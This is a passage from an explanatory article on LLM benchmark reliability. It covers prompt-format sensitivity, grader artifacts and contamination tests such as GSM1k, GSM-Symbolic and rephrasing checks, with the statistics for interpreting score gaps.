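| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Most of the range came from replies that the program couldn't read. Under the JSON wrapper, Phi-4 opened 85.3% of its replies with a code-block marker, although the instructions ruled it out. The program found an answer in only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. Across all combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper, ten extra points of parseability were associated with about eight extra points of accuracy, after adjusting for differences in all three. Unreadable replies explain little of Qwen's 2.4 points, because its parseability barely moved. With 200 questions per benchmark, those points could be mostly chance.

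These numbers come from a strict test of older models. Mehta capped replies at 24 tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning under the wrapper that calls for it, and all four models date from 2024 or earlier. The largest model was the steadiest, but four models are too few to show whether size was the reason. Many providers can now force a model to produce valid JSON, but the experiment did not use that feature.

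### Small changes to MMLU

MMLU is a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In a few-shot prompt, a separator, usually a line break, divides the solved examples. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator and changed nothing else.

| Model | Best score | Worst score | Spread | Standard deviation |
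|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) | 18.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (!) | 41.5 (#) | 23.5 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 29.4 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 16.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) | 45.6 | 8.8 |

Su and colleagues could put any of the three smaller models first by choosing the character. GPT-4o's spread is the most striking, but the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance across the 30 scores. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 6 points, which is still large for a change of one character.

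The same models' scores varied much less on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, where the spreads ran from 1.8 to 10.5 points. So sensitivity depends on the benchmark as well as the model. Part of the sensitivity seems to have come from difficulty identifying where one example ended and the next began. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt naming the separator, Qwen's average on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%.

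The full spread in scores across the 30 separator characters overstates the uncertainty in published scores, because evaluators usually separate examples with a line break and few would use a question mark or a closing bracket. Su and colleagues argue, however, that users might reasonably pick any of the 30.

Alzahrani and colleagues ranked 11 open models on MMLU under more than 20 variations of the benchmark, and some models moved by as many as eight places. When they shuffled the answer options in three subjects, Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and fell from third to ninth. However, those subjects have only about 300 questions in total, so each score has a margin of error of more than five points either way, and several of the models were within two points of each other. Some of the changes in rank in this test would have happened with any fresh sample of questions.

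Stronger evidence comes from the whole benchmark, where Alzahrani and colleagues put the correct answer in the same position for every question. Llama-2-7B normally scored 41.8%, but it got 66.4% when the answer was always A and 23.4% when it was always D. These changes measure the model's preference for a position. The new scores aren't fair alternatives to the original, since a model that always chose A would get 100% on the all-A version, but they show how much the placement of correct answers can raise or lower the score of a model with such a preference. Yi-34B, a stronger model, ranged only from 66.2% to 78.1%.

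Replacing the letters A to D with symbols also changed the ranking of the models. So did cloze scoring, in which the evaluator shows the model one option at a time and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. But cloze scoring also changes the task, because the model never sees the options together. Dropping the subject's name from the instructions, or writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", barely changed the ranking.

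### How sensitive recent models are

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models: six open ones and two commercial ones from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They applied four groups of edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in score within each group. The table shows these drops, in points, averaged over the benchmarks for some of the models.

| Model | Padding (spaces, quotation marks, line breaks) | Paraphrase | Added context | Typos and other word-level edits |
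|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 9.4 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as open ones. This is true for the word-level edits, but those make the text worse, for example by adding typos or deleting words. Padding is the closest thing in the table to a pure format change, and it lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than two points, compared with more than twenty for Llama-3.1-8B. The tests also limited GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, so they may understate how stable its scores are in normal use. However, letting Claude reason before answering only reduced its average drop under the most damaging word-level edits from 2.79 points to 2.38.

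A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though one swap between two adjacent models was enough to count as a change.

Option order now has almost no effect on the best models on tests that are easy for them. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of 1,037 law-school admission questions changed the scores of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.1 points each. One exception comes from *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, where shuffling changed Grok 4's score on one small test more than rerunning the test in the same order did. Shuffling generally hurt smaller models more in that study. *dQwen3.5* (2026) found a similar pattern in a family of experimental coding models, where changing the markers around the code raised a small model's score by up to 6.2 points and slightly lowered the scores of the largest ones.

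Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, propose that models become robust on a task once they master it. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, asking each question in 24 configurations, and counted a question as robust only if the model gave the same answer in all 24. On IMDB, where the task is to tell whether a film review is positive, the models scored 95% to 97% and were robust on 81% to 94% of the questions. Across all models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

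Some of that relationship is automatic, since a model that answers a question correctly in every configuration has also answered it consistently. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare their results with a model that succeeds at random at the same rate. This baseline is easy to beat because it treats all questions as equally hard, whereas some questions are consistently easy for real models. The configurations also varied the number of solved examples and the randomness of the output as well as the format, so the results don't isolate its effect. Models with similar scores can also differ in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, two OpenAI models scored within a point of each other, but the larger was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

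Even so, the general pattern fits the other 2026 results. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues infer that researchers can worry less about robustness because it will improve as scores rise. But benchmark users seem to have more reason to worry about it, because developers mostly compare new models on tests that are still hard, and by this account format matters most on those tests.

### Steady scores can hide unsteady answers

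In the LSAT experiment, small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers after the answer options were shuffled, while the strongest models changed 0.5% to 6.2%. The small models' scores barely moved because the gains and losses cancelled out, so total scores alone would have made these models look insensitive to option order.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, studied why this happens, using four small models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) that he fine-tuned in several ways. The best wording differed from question to question, and on average 54% of the variation between wordings did not fit a fixed ranking across questions. These differences did not all cancel out over a whole dataset, where the gap between the best and worst wording was still between 34% and 57% of the average score, depending on the model. His main score measures overlap with the expected text, so some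 of this gap reflects how the models phrased their answers.

Romanou and colleagues have a measure for the same instability. If a model gets question *i* right in a share $q_i$ of the formats, and its overall accuracy is *p*, its brittleness on a benchmark is

$$\Pi = \frac{\text{average of } q_i(1-q_i)}{p(1-p)}$$

Brittleness is the share of the total variance that comes from changing the format of a question. It was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. A model can have high brittleness even if its score barely changes. For example, a model that always gets 96% of the questions right, and gets the other 4% right in half of the formats, has a brittleness of 51%, although its score can only range from 96% to 100%. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of the changes between right and wrong answers may have come from randomness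 in the model's output. They therefore treat the figure as an upper limit.

### Why a score should carry a range

The usual error bar on a benchmark score covers only the uncertainty from which questions the benchmark contains. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 73.7% on MMLU over the 30 separators that Su and colleagues tried. With 14,042 questions, the standard error of such a score is about 0.4 points. The standard deviation between separators was 4.1 points, about ten times as large, and adding more questions would not reduce it. Averaging over ten randomly chosen separators would reduce the uncertainty from this choice to about 1.3 points.

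Giving every model the same prompt format can favour one of them by accident, because Sclar and colleagues found that the formats that suit one model are only weakly related to those that suit another. They recommend reporting the range of scores over a sample of plausible formats. Mehta would also report the wrapper, the prompt's length in tokens and the share of replies that the grader could parse. A range means little unless the evaluator also says how many formats there were and how they were chosen, since it grows with the number of formats. The average and standard deviation are easier to compare across studies.

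Only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results, according to Ulurmak and Kurban.

The range of formats to test depends on what the score is for. A claim that one model reasons better than another should hold under any format a sensible evaluator might pick. A company whose product will always use the same prompt format only needs to test that one.

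## Whether format sensitivity is evidence of gaming

People who read format sensitivity as gaming argue roughly that a model with the capability would answer the same way under any harmless change of format. When a model doesn't, they think the best explanation is that training fitted it to the benchmark's original format, so its score in that format is inflated.

*Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to MMLU. The researchers had another language model, DeepSeek 3, rephrase the questions but not the answer options, then compared 26 models on the two versions. Scores fell by only about 1.3 points on average, but 20 of the 26 models did significantly worse on the new wording. The conference version of the paper covers 32 models, and the scores of more than 80% of them changed significantly.

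Their significance test is McNemar's, which uses only the questions whose result changed:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here *b* is the number of questions a model gets right only in the original wording, and *c* is the number it gets right only in the new one. Cohen-Inger and colleagues count it as evidence of overfitting when *b* is significantly larger than *c*. But the test only rules out chance. With 14,042 questions, it can detect a difference of about one percentage point, whatever the cause.

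The rephrasing itself may have caused the drop in scores. A law question that ended "he will most likely be found…" became "what is the most probable outcome?", with the same answer options. Cohen-Inger and colleagues describe the new version as more open-ended, so the rephrasing changed more than the wording. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) suggests memorisation as a possible reason for similar drops on ARC, a school science test, but notes that awkward paraphrases may explain part of them and that it did not check for contamination.

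A symptom that most models show is also weak evidence against any one of them. Suppose that 30% of the 26 models had gamed scores and the test caught every one. Since the test flagged 77% of all the models, it must also have flagged 67% of the clean ones. A flagged model would then have a 39% chance of having a gamed score, up from 30%. Far more than 30% of the models may be overfitted, as Cohen-Inger and colleagues would presumably argue, but the test can't establish that because they had no models known to be clean to try it on.

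They also found that higher-scoring models lost more points, and they suspect that these models rely on familiar phrasing. But lower-scoring models may have lost less because a model near chance has few points to lose. Aquila-7B fell only from 32.6% to 31.8%, but that was a tenth of its margin over guessing. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 81.4% to 78.7%, a twentieth of its margin. Better evidence for their view is that Llama-3.2-3B, at 56%, lost nothing, while Yi-1.5-6B, at 63%, lost 2.7 points. If the new wording were simply harder, it should have hurt both. Still, the difference between those two models could be general brittleness rather than reliance on familiar phrasing.

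### Drops that the grader causes

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) dispute the second step, that the model really does answer differently. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates, and marked the answers in two ways. The first was the usual rigid scoring, which picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability on multiple-choice questions and compares the reply with a stored answer by fixed rules on most others. For the second, they gave a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

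Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge scoring, the standard deviation was half a point. It also fell for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the improvement isn't only due to newer models being less sensitive to the template.

The rankings became steadier too. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of templates (1 means the same order every time). On the multiple-choice tests, they could run both scoring methods only for the four open models. The last column shows how often human annotators gave Gemma-2's answers to a question the same mark under all 12 templates. They checked 50 questions from each benchmark.

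| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

The judge seems trustworthy, since its verdicts closely matched those of the human annotators and a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge. Rankings can also be steady without a judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based grader accepts equivalent expressions, and the rankings were equally steady with both methods (0.96).

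So a good deal of reported sensitivity comes from the grader, as it did when Phi-4 wrapped its JSON in a code-block marker in Mehta's experiment. An evaluator should re-mark the replies before interpreting a drop in score. But Hua and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct. On GPQA, nearly half of the questions changed from right to wrong or back at least once. That count includes questions where only one of the twelve results differed, but the ranking of the four models on GPQA was also still fairly unstable. On the multiple-choice tests, all 12 templates also keep the question's wording and the order of the options the same. The study therefore provides no evidence about paraphrased questions or shuffled options, the changes that evaluators mostly use to look for contamination.

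### Brittleness on material the model never saw

Even if the drop survives careful marking, the third step still requires clean models' scores to be steady. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), a survey, states the assumption behind such checks, which is that a model scores much higher on a dataset than on a similar modified one if it has seen the original, and doesn't if it hasn't. The second part is doubtful, because clean base models lost about 21 points on paraphrased HellaSwag questions in the reanalysis mentioned earlier.

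Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, offer an explanation of format sensitivity that doesn't require exposure to the benchmark. They gave eight open models 12 prompts for each question on four benchmarks and measured how often a pair of prompts produced one right answer and one wrong one. On the easier benchmarks, models with higher scores were also less sensitive to the prompt. The prompt also mattered less when a model was more confident in the correct answer. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was consistent across prompts on a commonsense test but was the most sensitive of all the models on MATH. This fits the finding by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues that models become more robust as they master a task, and are brittle on material they have only partly learned.

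If that is right, format sensitivity may even be evidence against gaming, because training on a leaked question should make a model more confident of the answer and so less sensitive to the prompt.

Memorisation also predicts that rewording questions will mostly turn right answers into wrong ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording turned wrong answers into right ones as well, which memory of the original wording can't explain. The paper argues that signs of contamination may partly be ordinary sensitivity to paraphrase.

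### Comparing two drops

An evaluator can fix this by applying to format the subtraction that Opoku and Banahene used for rewritten questions. The evaluator reformats the benchmark and a matched set of fresh questions in the same way, then compares the drops in score.

In a hypothetical example, reformatting lowers a model's score from 88% to 80% on the benchmark and from 79% to 73% on the fresh set. Since the model also loses six points on the fresh set, only two of the eight points lost on the benchmark are specific to it.

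Those two points have a wide margin of error. If a share *l* of the answers in one set go from right to wrong and a share *g* from wrong to right, the drop is *l* − *g*, and the standard error of the difference between the two drops is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{l_1+g_1-(l_1-g_1)^2}{n_1}+\frac{l_2+g_2-(l_2-g_2)^2}{n_2}}$$

Suppose a format change turns 12% of the benchmark answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, while the fresh set has 12% and 6%. The benchmark score then falls two points more than the fresh score. With 1,000 questions in each set, the standard error of that difference is 1.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to 5.6. With only 200 fresh questions, the standard error is 3.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points, the evaluator would need about 6,500 questions in each set, which is more than most people could write.

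The result also depends on the scale. If reformatting removes a fixed fraction of a model's correct answers, the fresh set's loss of 6 points out of 79 predicts a loss of 6.7 points on the benchmark, which leaves 1.3 points unexplained. If the questions have four options and reformatting removes a fixed fraction of the model's margin over guessing, the predicted loss is 7 points, which leaves 1 point unexplained. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the scores.

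The comparison finds only inflation that is tied to particular questions. A model trained on the benchmark's format, but not its questions, would do unusually well on any question in that format, including the fresh ones. Changing the format would then cause a large drop on both the original and the fresh questions, and subtracting one drop from the other would hide the gaming that format sensitivity was supposed to reveal. Reference models help. If similar models lose two points on the fresh set and this one loses six, fitting to the format is a plausible explanation, although so is general brittleness.

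### The memorised letter

Moving the correct option to a different letter tests a much more specific prediction than other format changes do. If a model has learned that the answer to a certain question is C without learning why, it will still choose C after the evaluator moves the correct option from C to A.

*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) applies a version of this test to models that handle images, shuffling the options so that the right one always leaves its original position. It treats high sensitivity to order as a sign of contamination. But a preference for one position produces the same drop in accuracy. In the radiator question, Phi-3-mini kept choosing A wherever "heat" was placed, just as it would have if it had memorised the letter.

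The positions of the wrong answers are more informative. Suppose the evaluator balances the test so that the correct option moves equally often between every pair of positions, and shuffles the other options at random. With four options, a model that has no memory of the letters will put about a third of its wrong answers on the correct option's old letter. This holds however strongly the model prefers one position, because that position is the old letter only as often as any other. If the model gets 240 questions wrong after the move, about 80 of its answers should fall on the old letter, and up to about 94 could be chance. A count of 140 would be hard to explain unless the model remembered the old letters. *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) accounts for position preference differently. It asks a model to pick the original text of a benchmark item from among altered copies, and puts the original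 in the positions that the model chooses least.

An evaluator with access to a model's probabilities can look directly for a memorised option order. The method in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) computes the probability the model assigns to a question with its options in every possible order, then checks whether one order stands out. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) tested a version of it on planted leaks in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*. They trained four models on 300 questions and held back 300 similar ones. The test's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of leaks found, was between 78 and 96. Flagging all 600 questions would have scored 67. The conditions were favourable because the models were trained on the leaked questions ten times. Some options also have a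 natural order (10, 20, 30, 40), to which even a model that had never seen the question would probably assign a higher probability.

Another variant, from *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), makes questions easier by replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions in the benchmark. A model that understands the question should score higher, because the new options are obviously wrong. If a model has only memorised which phrases are correct answers, all four options now fit, so its score should rise little or even fall. This design is better than most because the two kinds of model should show different changes in score. It is less useful for a model that already scores near 100% and has no room to improve.

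### Taking away what the question needs

Evaluators can reformat a question without removing any information and check whether the model fails. They can also remove information that the answer requires and check whether the model is still right, on the theory that it must then have got the answer from somewhere else.

Hidayat and colleagues also tried this, cutting each question to its last seven words. On the planted leaks, the test's F1 scores ranged from 51 to 71, so in some settings it did worse than flagging every question. A model can often choose sensibly from the options and part of the question, and a model that has seen a question may still get it wrong.

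Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied where the surviving answers come from. They used MNLI, an old and widely copied benchmark of sentence pairs. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. ANLI sets the same task, but its writers composed hypotheses to fool strong models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns and measured how much of each system's margin over guessing was left:

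$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{without nouns}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

where *s* is the score and *c* the score from guessing. RoBERTa, an older model that they trained on MNLI's training set, fell from 87.8% to 72.8%. Guessing gets 33.3%, so it kept 72% of its margin. All the systems that answer directly, including seven large language models, kept 36% to 72% on MNLI and only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept about the same on both (43% and 38%), though on only 400 items per task.

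Raw accuracy can also be misleading here. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items and kept only 22% of its margin by raw accuracy. Correcting for its bias toward that answer raised the figure to 49%.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little evidence that models label MNLI sentence pairs without nouns by remembering the benchmark, though memory is the obvious explanation because people often can't label such pairs. For two of the models, both from the OLMo 3 family, they could search public training data from the previous OLMo generation. They found text from 21% of MNLI's premises and from more than 70% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI, the benchmark on which the models did worse without nouns. For all four open models, they then compared items whose premises appeared in that data with items whose premises didn't. Only seven of 80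 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. The search would have missed paraphrased copies, and nobody outside the companies can search the hosted models' data.

The alternative is that the model uses a shortcut. MNLI's writers often produced contradictions by adding a word such as "not", so a simple classifier given only the hypothesis gets 54% right. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other models write new hypotheses, mostly for sentences from Wikipedia pages dated after 1 September 2026, and human volunteers checked the labels. Of the new pairs, 168 imitated MNLI's style and 148 avoided its known cues.

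The pattern appeared again on these new pairs. When the researchers removed nouns, the eight language models kept 50% to 75% of their margin on the MNLI-style pairs and 37% to 57% on the others. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and similar words, the order reversed, with the models keeping 42% to 59% on the MNLI-style pairs and 62% to 74% on the others. No model could have memorised these sentences, so memorisation can't explain the reversal. The set is small, though, and most pairs had only one human label.

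A third explanation is that the models had already learned the subject. This is most likely what happened on BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies an evidence passage with each yes/no question. Without any passage, the models kept 64% to 89% of their margin on a measure of how well they ranked "yes" questions above "no" questions. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so there was no obvious shortcut, and the researchers found no sign of memorisation.

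An evaluator therefore can't tell from retained accuracy alone whether a model remembers the question, exploits a cue in what is left, or knows the subject. Ruling out memory requires new questions, and exposing a shortcut requires removing the cue. A shortcut can still make a score overstate how well a model reads, and if developers train towards it, they are doing targeted optimisation. Keeping the test questions secret wouldn't fix this, because the shortcut doesn't depend on a leak.

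### Why a steady score does not clear a model

Some evaluators treat stable scores under rephrasing as evidence against contamination. *MathConstruct* (2025) used GPT-4o to rephrase its olympiad-style maths problems, found that 12 models scored about the same on both versions, and took this to suggest minimal contamination. One of the models, o1-mini, dropped by 4.0 ± 3.6 points, which is significant on its own but not after correcting for 12 tests.

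A steady score across formats is decent evidence that a model has not memorized the exact wording. It is much less informative if the model's training data contained the questions in many forms. Hua and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-training sets already present tasks in many different templates. If leaked test questions are varied in the same way, with shuffled options and new wording each time, the model learns the answer without tying it to a letter or a phrase.

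Several experiments show that leaked test material can raise scores even when its wording differs from the test's. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions, and its scores rose to what Angulo and colleagues describe as GPT-4 levels. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) found that models that handle pictures and text got inflated scores on a benchmark after training on a paraphrased version of it. In the matched-pair experiments of *LeakScale*, Singh found that the advantage from a leaked answer persisted when the task was paraphrased or rebuilt with the same structure.

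Contamination can also raise scores on questions that never leaked. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) trained three models on reworded duplicates of some questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The models' scores also rose on other MuSR questions, by about as much as training on exact copies would have raised them.

Comparing the two drops fails in the same way. If the model in the invented example had trained on the leaked questions in twenty formats, a format change might lower its score from 88% to 87% on the benchmark and from 79% to 78% on the fresh set. Both drops are one point, so the difference between them is zero, even though the leak could account for the whole nine-point gap between the two sets.

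## Comparing scores on familiar and novel questions

The nine points in that example are a novelty gap, which is the score on a benchmark's familiar questions minus the score on comparable questions that the model cannot have seen:

$$\text{novelty gap} = S_{\text{familiar}} - S_{\text{novel}}$$

Changing a question's format only tests whether a model depends on how the question looks. New questions test whether the model depends on having seen the questions before, so they can expose one that learned leaked answers in twenty formats. If the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones, the model's score on them estimates its counterfactual score, and the gap between its scores on the old and new questions estimates the inflation. The gap will underestimate the inflation if training on leaked questions also helped with unleaked ones, as it did on MuSR.

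Evaluators have four main ways to get novel questions. With any of them, memorization can still raise a model's score on the novel questions, and scores on familiar and novel questions can differ for reasons other than memorization.

| Method | What the evaluator does | What a model can still reuse | Innocent reason for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | Writes new questions by the benchmark's original recipe | Practice on the same style | The new questions are harder |
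| Template | Keeps an old question and changes its names and numbers | The steps of the solution | The arithmetic is harder |
| Altered task | Changes a requirement so that the old answer fails | Most of the old solution | The new requirement is harder to meet |
| Dated questions | Uses questions published after the model's training ended | Practice on earlier questions | Topics and difficulty change over time |

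Replicas give a model the least material to reuse from training, but they cost the most to produce. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Emperor’s New Clothes in Benchmarking?* that GPQA's 448 expert-written questions cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each.

### GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a replica built at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. A typical new problem is to find the price at which Lee must sell six shares, bought at $40 each, to make a $24 profit.

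The team matched the difficulty in stages. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps and wrote a new one that took as many, without using a language model. The mix of step counts followed GSM8K's. A second annotator then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. That cut 2,108 problems to 1,419, and a quality audit left 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, which can make arithmetic harder for a model, so the team dropped more of them until the sizes of the answers matched, which left 1,205.

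In the first of three checks, annotators tried to pick out one GSM1k problem mixed with four from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In the second check, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests that GSM1k is slightly easier, if anything. But with so few people, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.8 problems either way, so the check could have missed a moderate difference in difficulty.

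The third check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have trained on GSM8K because the models or their training data were older than it. They scored about the same on both sets, but they solved almost none of the problems in either, so they couldn't have shown a gap. They would be the ideal control if they were good at arithmetic.

The results cover models from 2024 and earlier, so they are now mostly useful for demonstrating the method. The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop, and several Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

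Zhang and colleagues also addressed some of the grading problems that can create a false gap. They raised the limit on answer length from 256 tokens to 1,000, because the default cut some models off mid-solution, and had people re-read a sample of badly formatted answers. They also tried other prompts, including one whose solved examples did not come from GSM8K, and the general pattern held each time.

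Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped 6 points and still solved just over half of GSM1k. To see whether luck could explain that drop, take scores of 58% and 52%. The two sets contain different questions, so the standard error of the gap is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{1319} + \frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{1205}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. This model's drop is unlikely to be luck, but among 50 clean models, one or two would probably show a drop that passes the same test by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns across a model family than on any single model. For a model that scores about 90% on both sets, a gap has to exceed 2.3 points to be significant.

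### What caused the gaps

If leaked questions caused the gaps, the models with the largest gaps should also assign unusually high probability to GSM8K's text. Zhang and colleagues measured this as the average log-probability a model assigns to each character of the test set. The rank correlation between this measure and the gap was 0.36 (p = 0.03). The correlation is in the expected direction, but its square is only 0.13, so the measure leaves most of the variation in the ranking of the gaps unexplained.

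Some models were exceptions. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps, although the test set's text was not especially predictable to it. Its developers had trained it with a reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this process passed on the correct reasoning without the questions themselves. The Llemma models showed almost no gap, even though the text was predictable to them and their developers had reported a few GSM8K examples in the training data. Mixtral-8x22B and its instruction-trained version had similar gaps, but their log-probabilities were the lowest and highest of all the models.

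Zhang and colleagues mention targeted optimisation and adaptive overfitting as possible causes of a gap like Math-Shepherd's, but the gap alone doesn't show which one caused it.

The strongest models show no gap, perhaps because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or perhaps because the models were trained on the test questions but can solve new problems just as well. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and they doubt that the company kept the test data away from its largest model alone. A leak also can't add more than five points to the score of a model that would have scored 95% without it.

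It is hard to keep a replica benchmark's questions out of training data. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private, but testing commercial models meant sending the questions to the providers, so they held back a few extra problems in case the providers trained on the rest. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, and a published replica can end up in training data as easily as the benchmark it copies.

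### New numbers in old questions

A template can turn one old question into thousands of new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K's test set and replaced their names and numbers with variables. It set a range for each number and added conditions, such as requiring a division to come out whole. A program then filled in each template 50 times, giving 50 test sets of 100 questions each. Every version of a question took the same steps to solve.

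Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the 50 new sets, often by more than one standard deviation. That gap can still be small. Gemma-2-9B's scores on the new sets spanned just over 12 points, which for 50 draws corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The drops were larger for Gemma-2-9B, Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Mathstral-7B, and negligible for Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o.

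If each model were equally likely to score higher on the original or the new questions, 21 or more out of 25 would do better on the originals only about once in two thousand times. But those odds assume that the 25 results are independent, and every model answered the same 100 original questions. If the original numbers happened to be a little easier than the typical new ones, nearly every model would have scored higher on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the new numbers close to the range of the old ones, and they checked that models' arithmetic stayed accurate across the wider range.

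The pattern across models is stronger evidence than the count. The families with the larger drops here (Phi, Gemma and Mistral, which includes Mathstral) also did worse on GSM1k, whose problems are entirely different. GPT-4o's negligible drop fits the GSM1k results too. An unlucky choice of numbers in one study would not produce the same pattern in the other.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed names and numbers separately. Scores stayed close to the original when only the names changed, fell more when only the numbers changed, and fell furthest when both changed. Either memorised answers or weak arithmetic would produce this result. A memorised answer stays correct when the names change but not when the numbers do.

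GSM-Symbolic drew a much broader conclusion, that the language models of the time could not reason logically and copied steps from their training data. Its most dramatic evidence was that accuracy fell by up to 65% when a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't was added to the questions. A distracting clause makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original, so that experiment doesn't measure the effect of novelty. The claim was also about models from 2024, so it is a poor guide to current ones.

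As Zhang and colleagues point out, templates also cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, because they vary existing questions. A model that has memorised the method for each of the 100 problems can solve all 5,000 versions and show no gap. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) therefore treat their own test with changed names and numbers as a check on sensitivity, and say it can't establish that the original questions were absent from training.

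### Questions published after training

Some benchmarks avoid the writing problem by collecting questions as they appear. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, continually adds new problems, which *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) describes as preventing leaks by construction. MathArena tests models on new mathematics competitions soon after they take place. An evaluator can then compare a model's score on problems from before its training cutoff with its score on later ones.

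Having few questions seriously limits these comparisons. The AIME, an American school competition that developers often use as a benchmark, has 30 problems a year. If a model scores 80% in two different years, the difference has a 95% interval of about 20 points either way. Running each problem many times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but the uncertainty from having so few problems remains. One year's contest can also be harder than the last. Contestants' results help by showing how much harder people found it, though problems that are harder for people aren't always harder for models.

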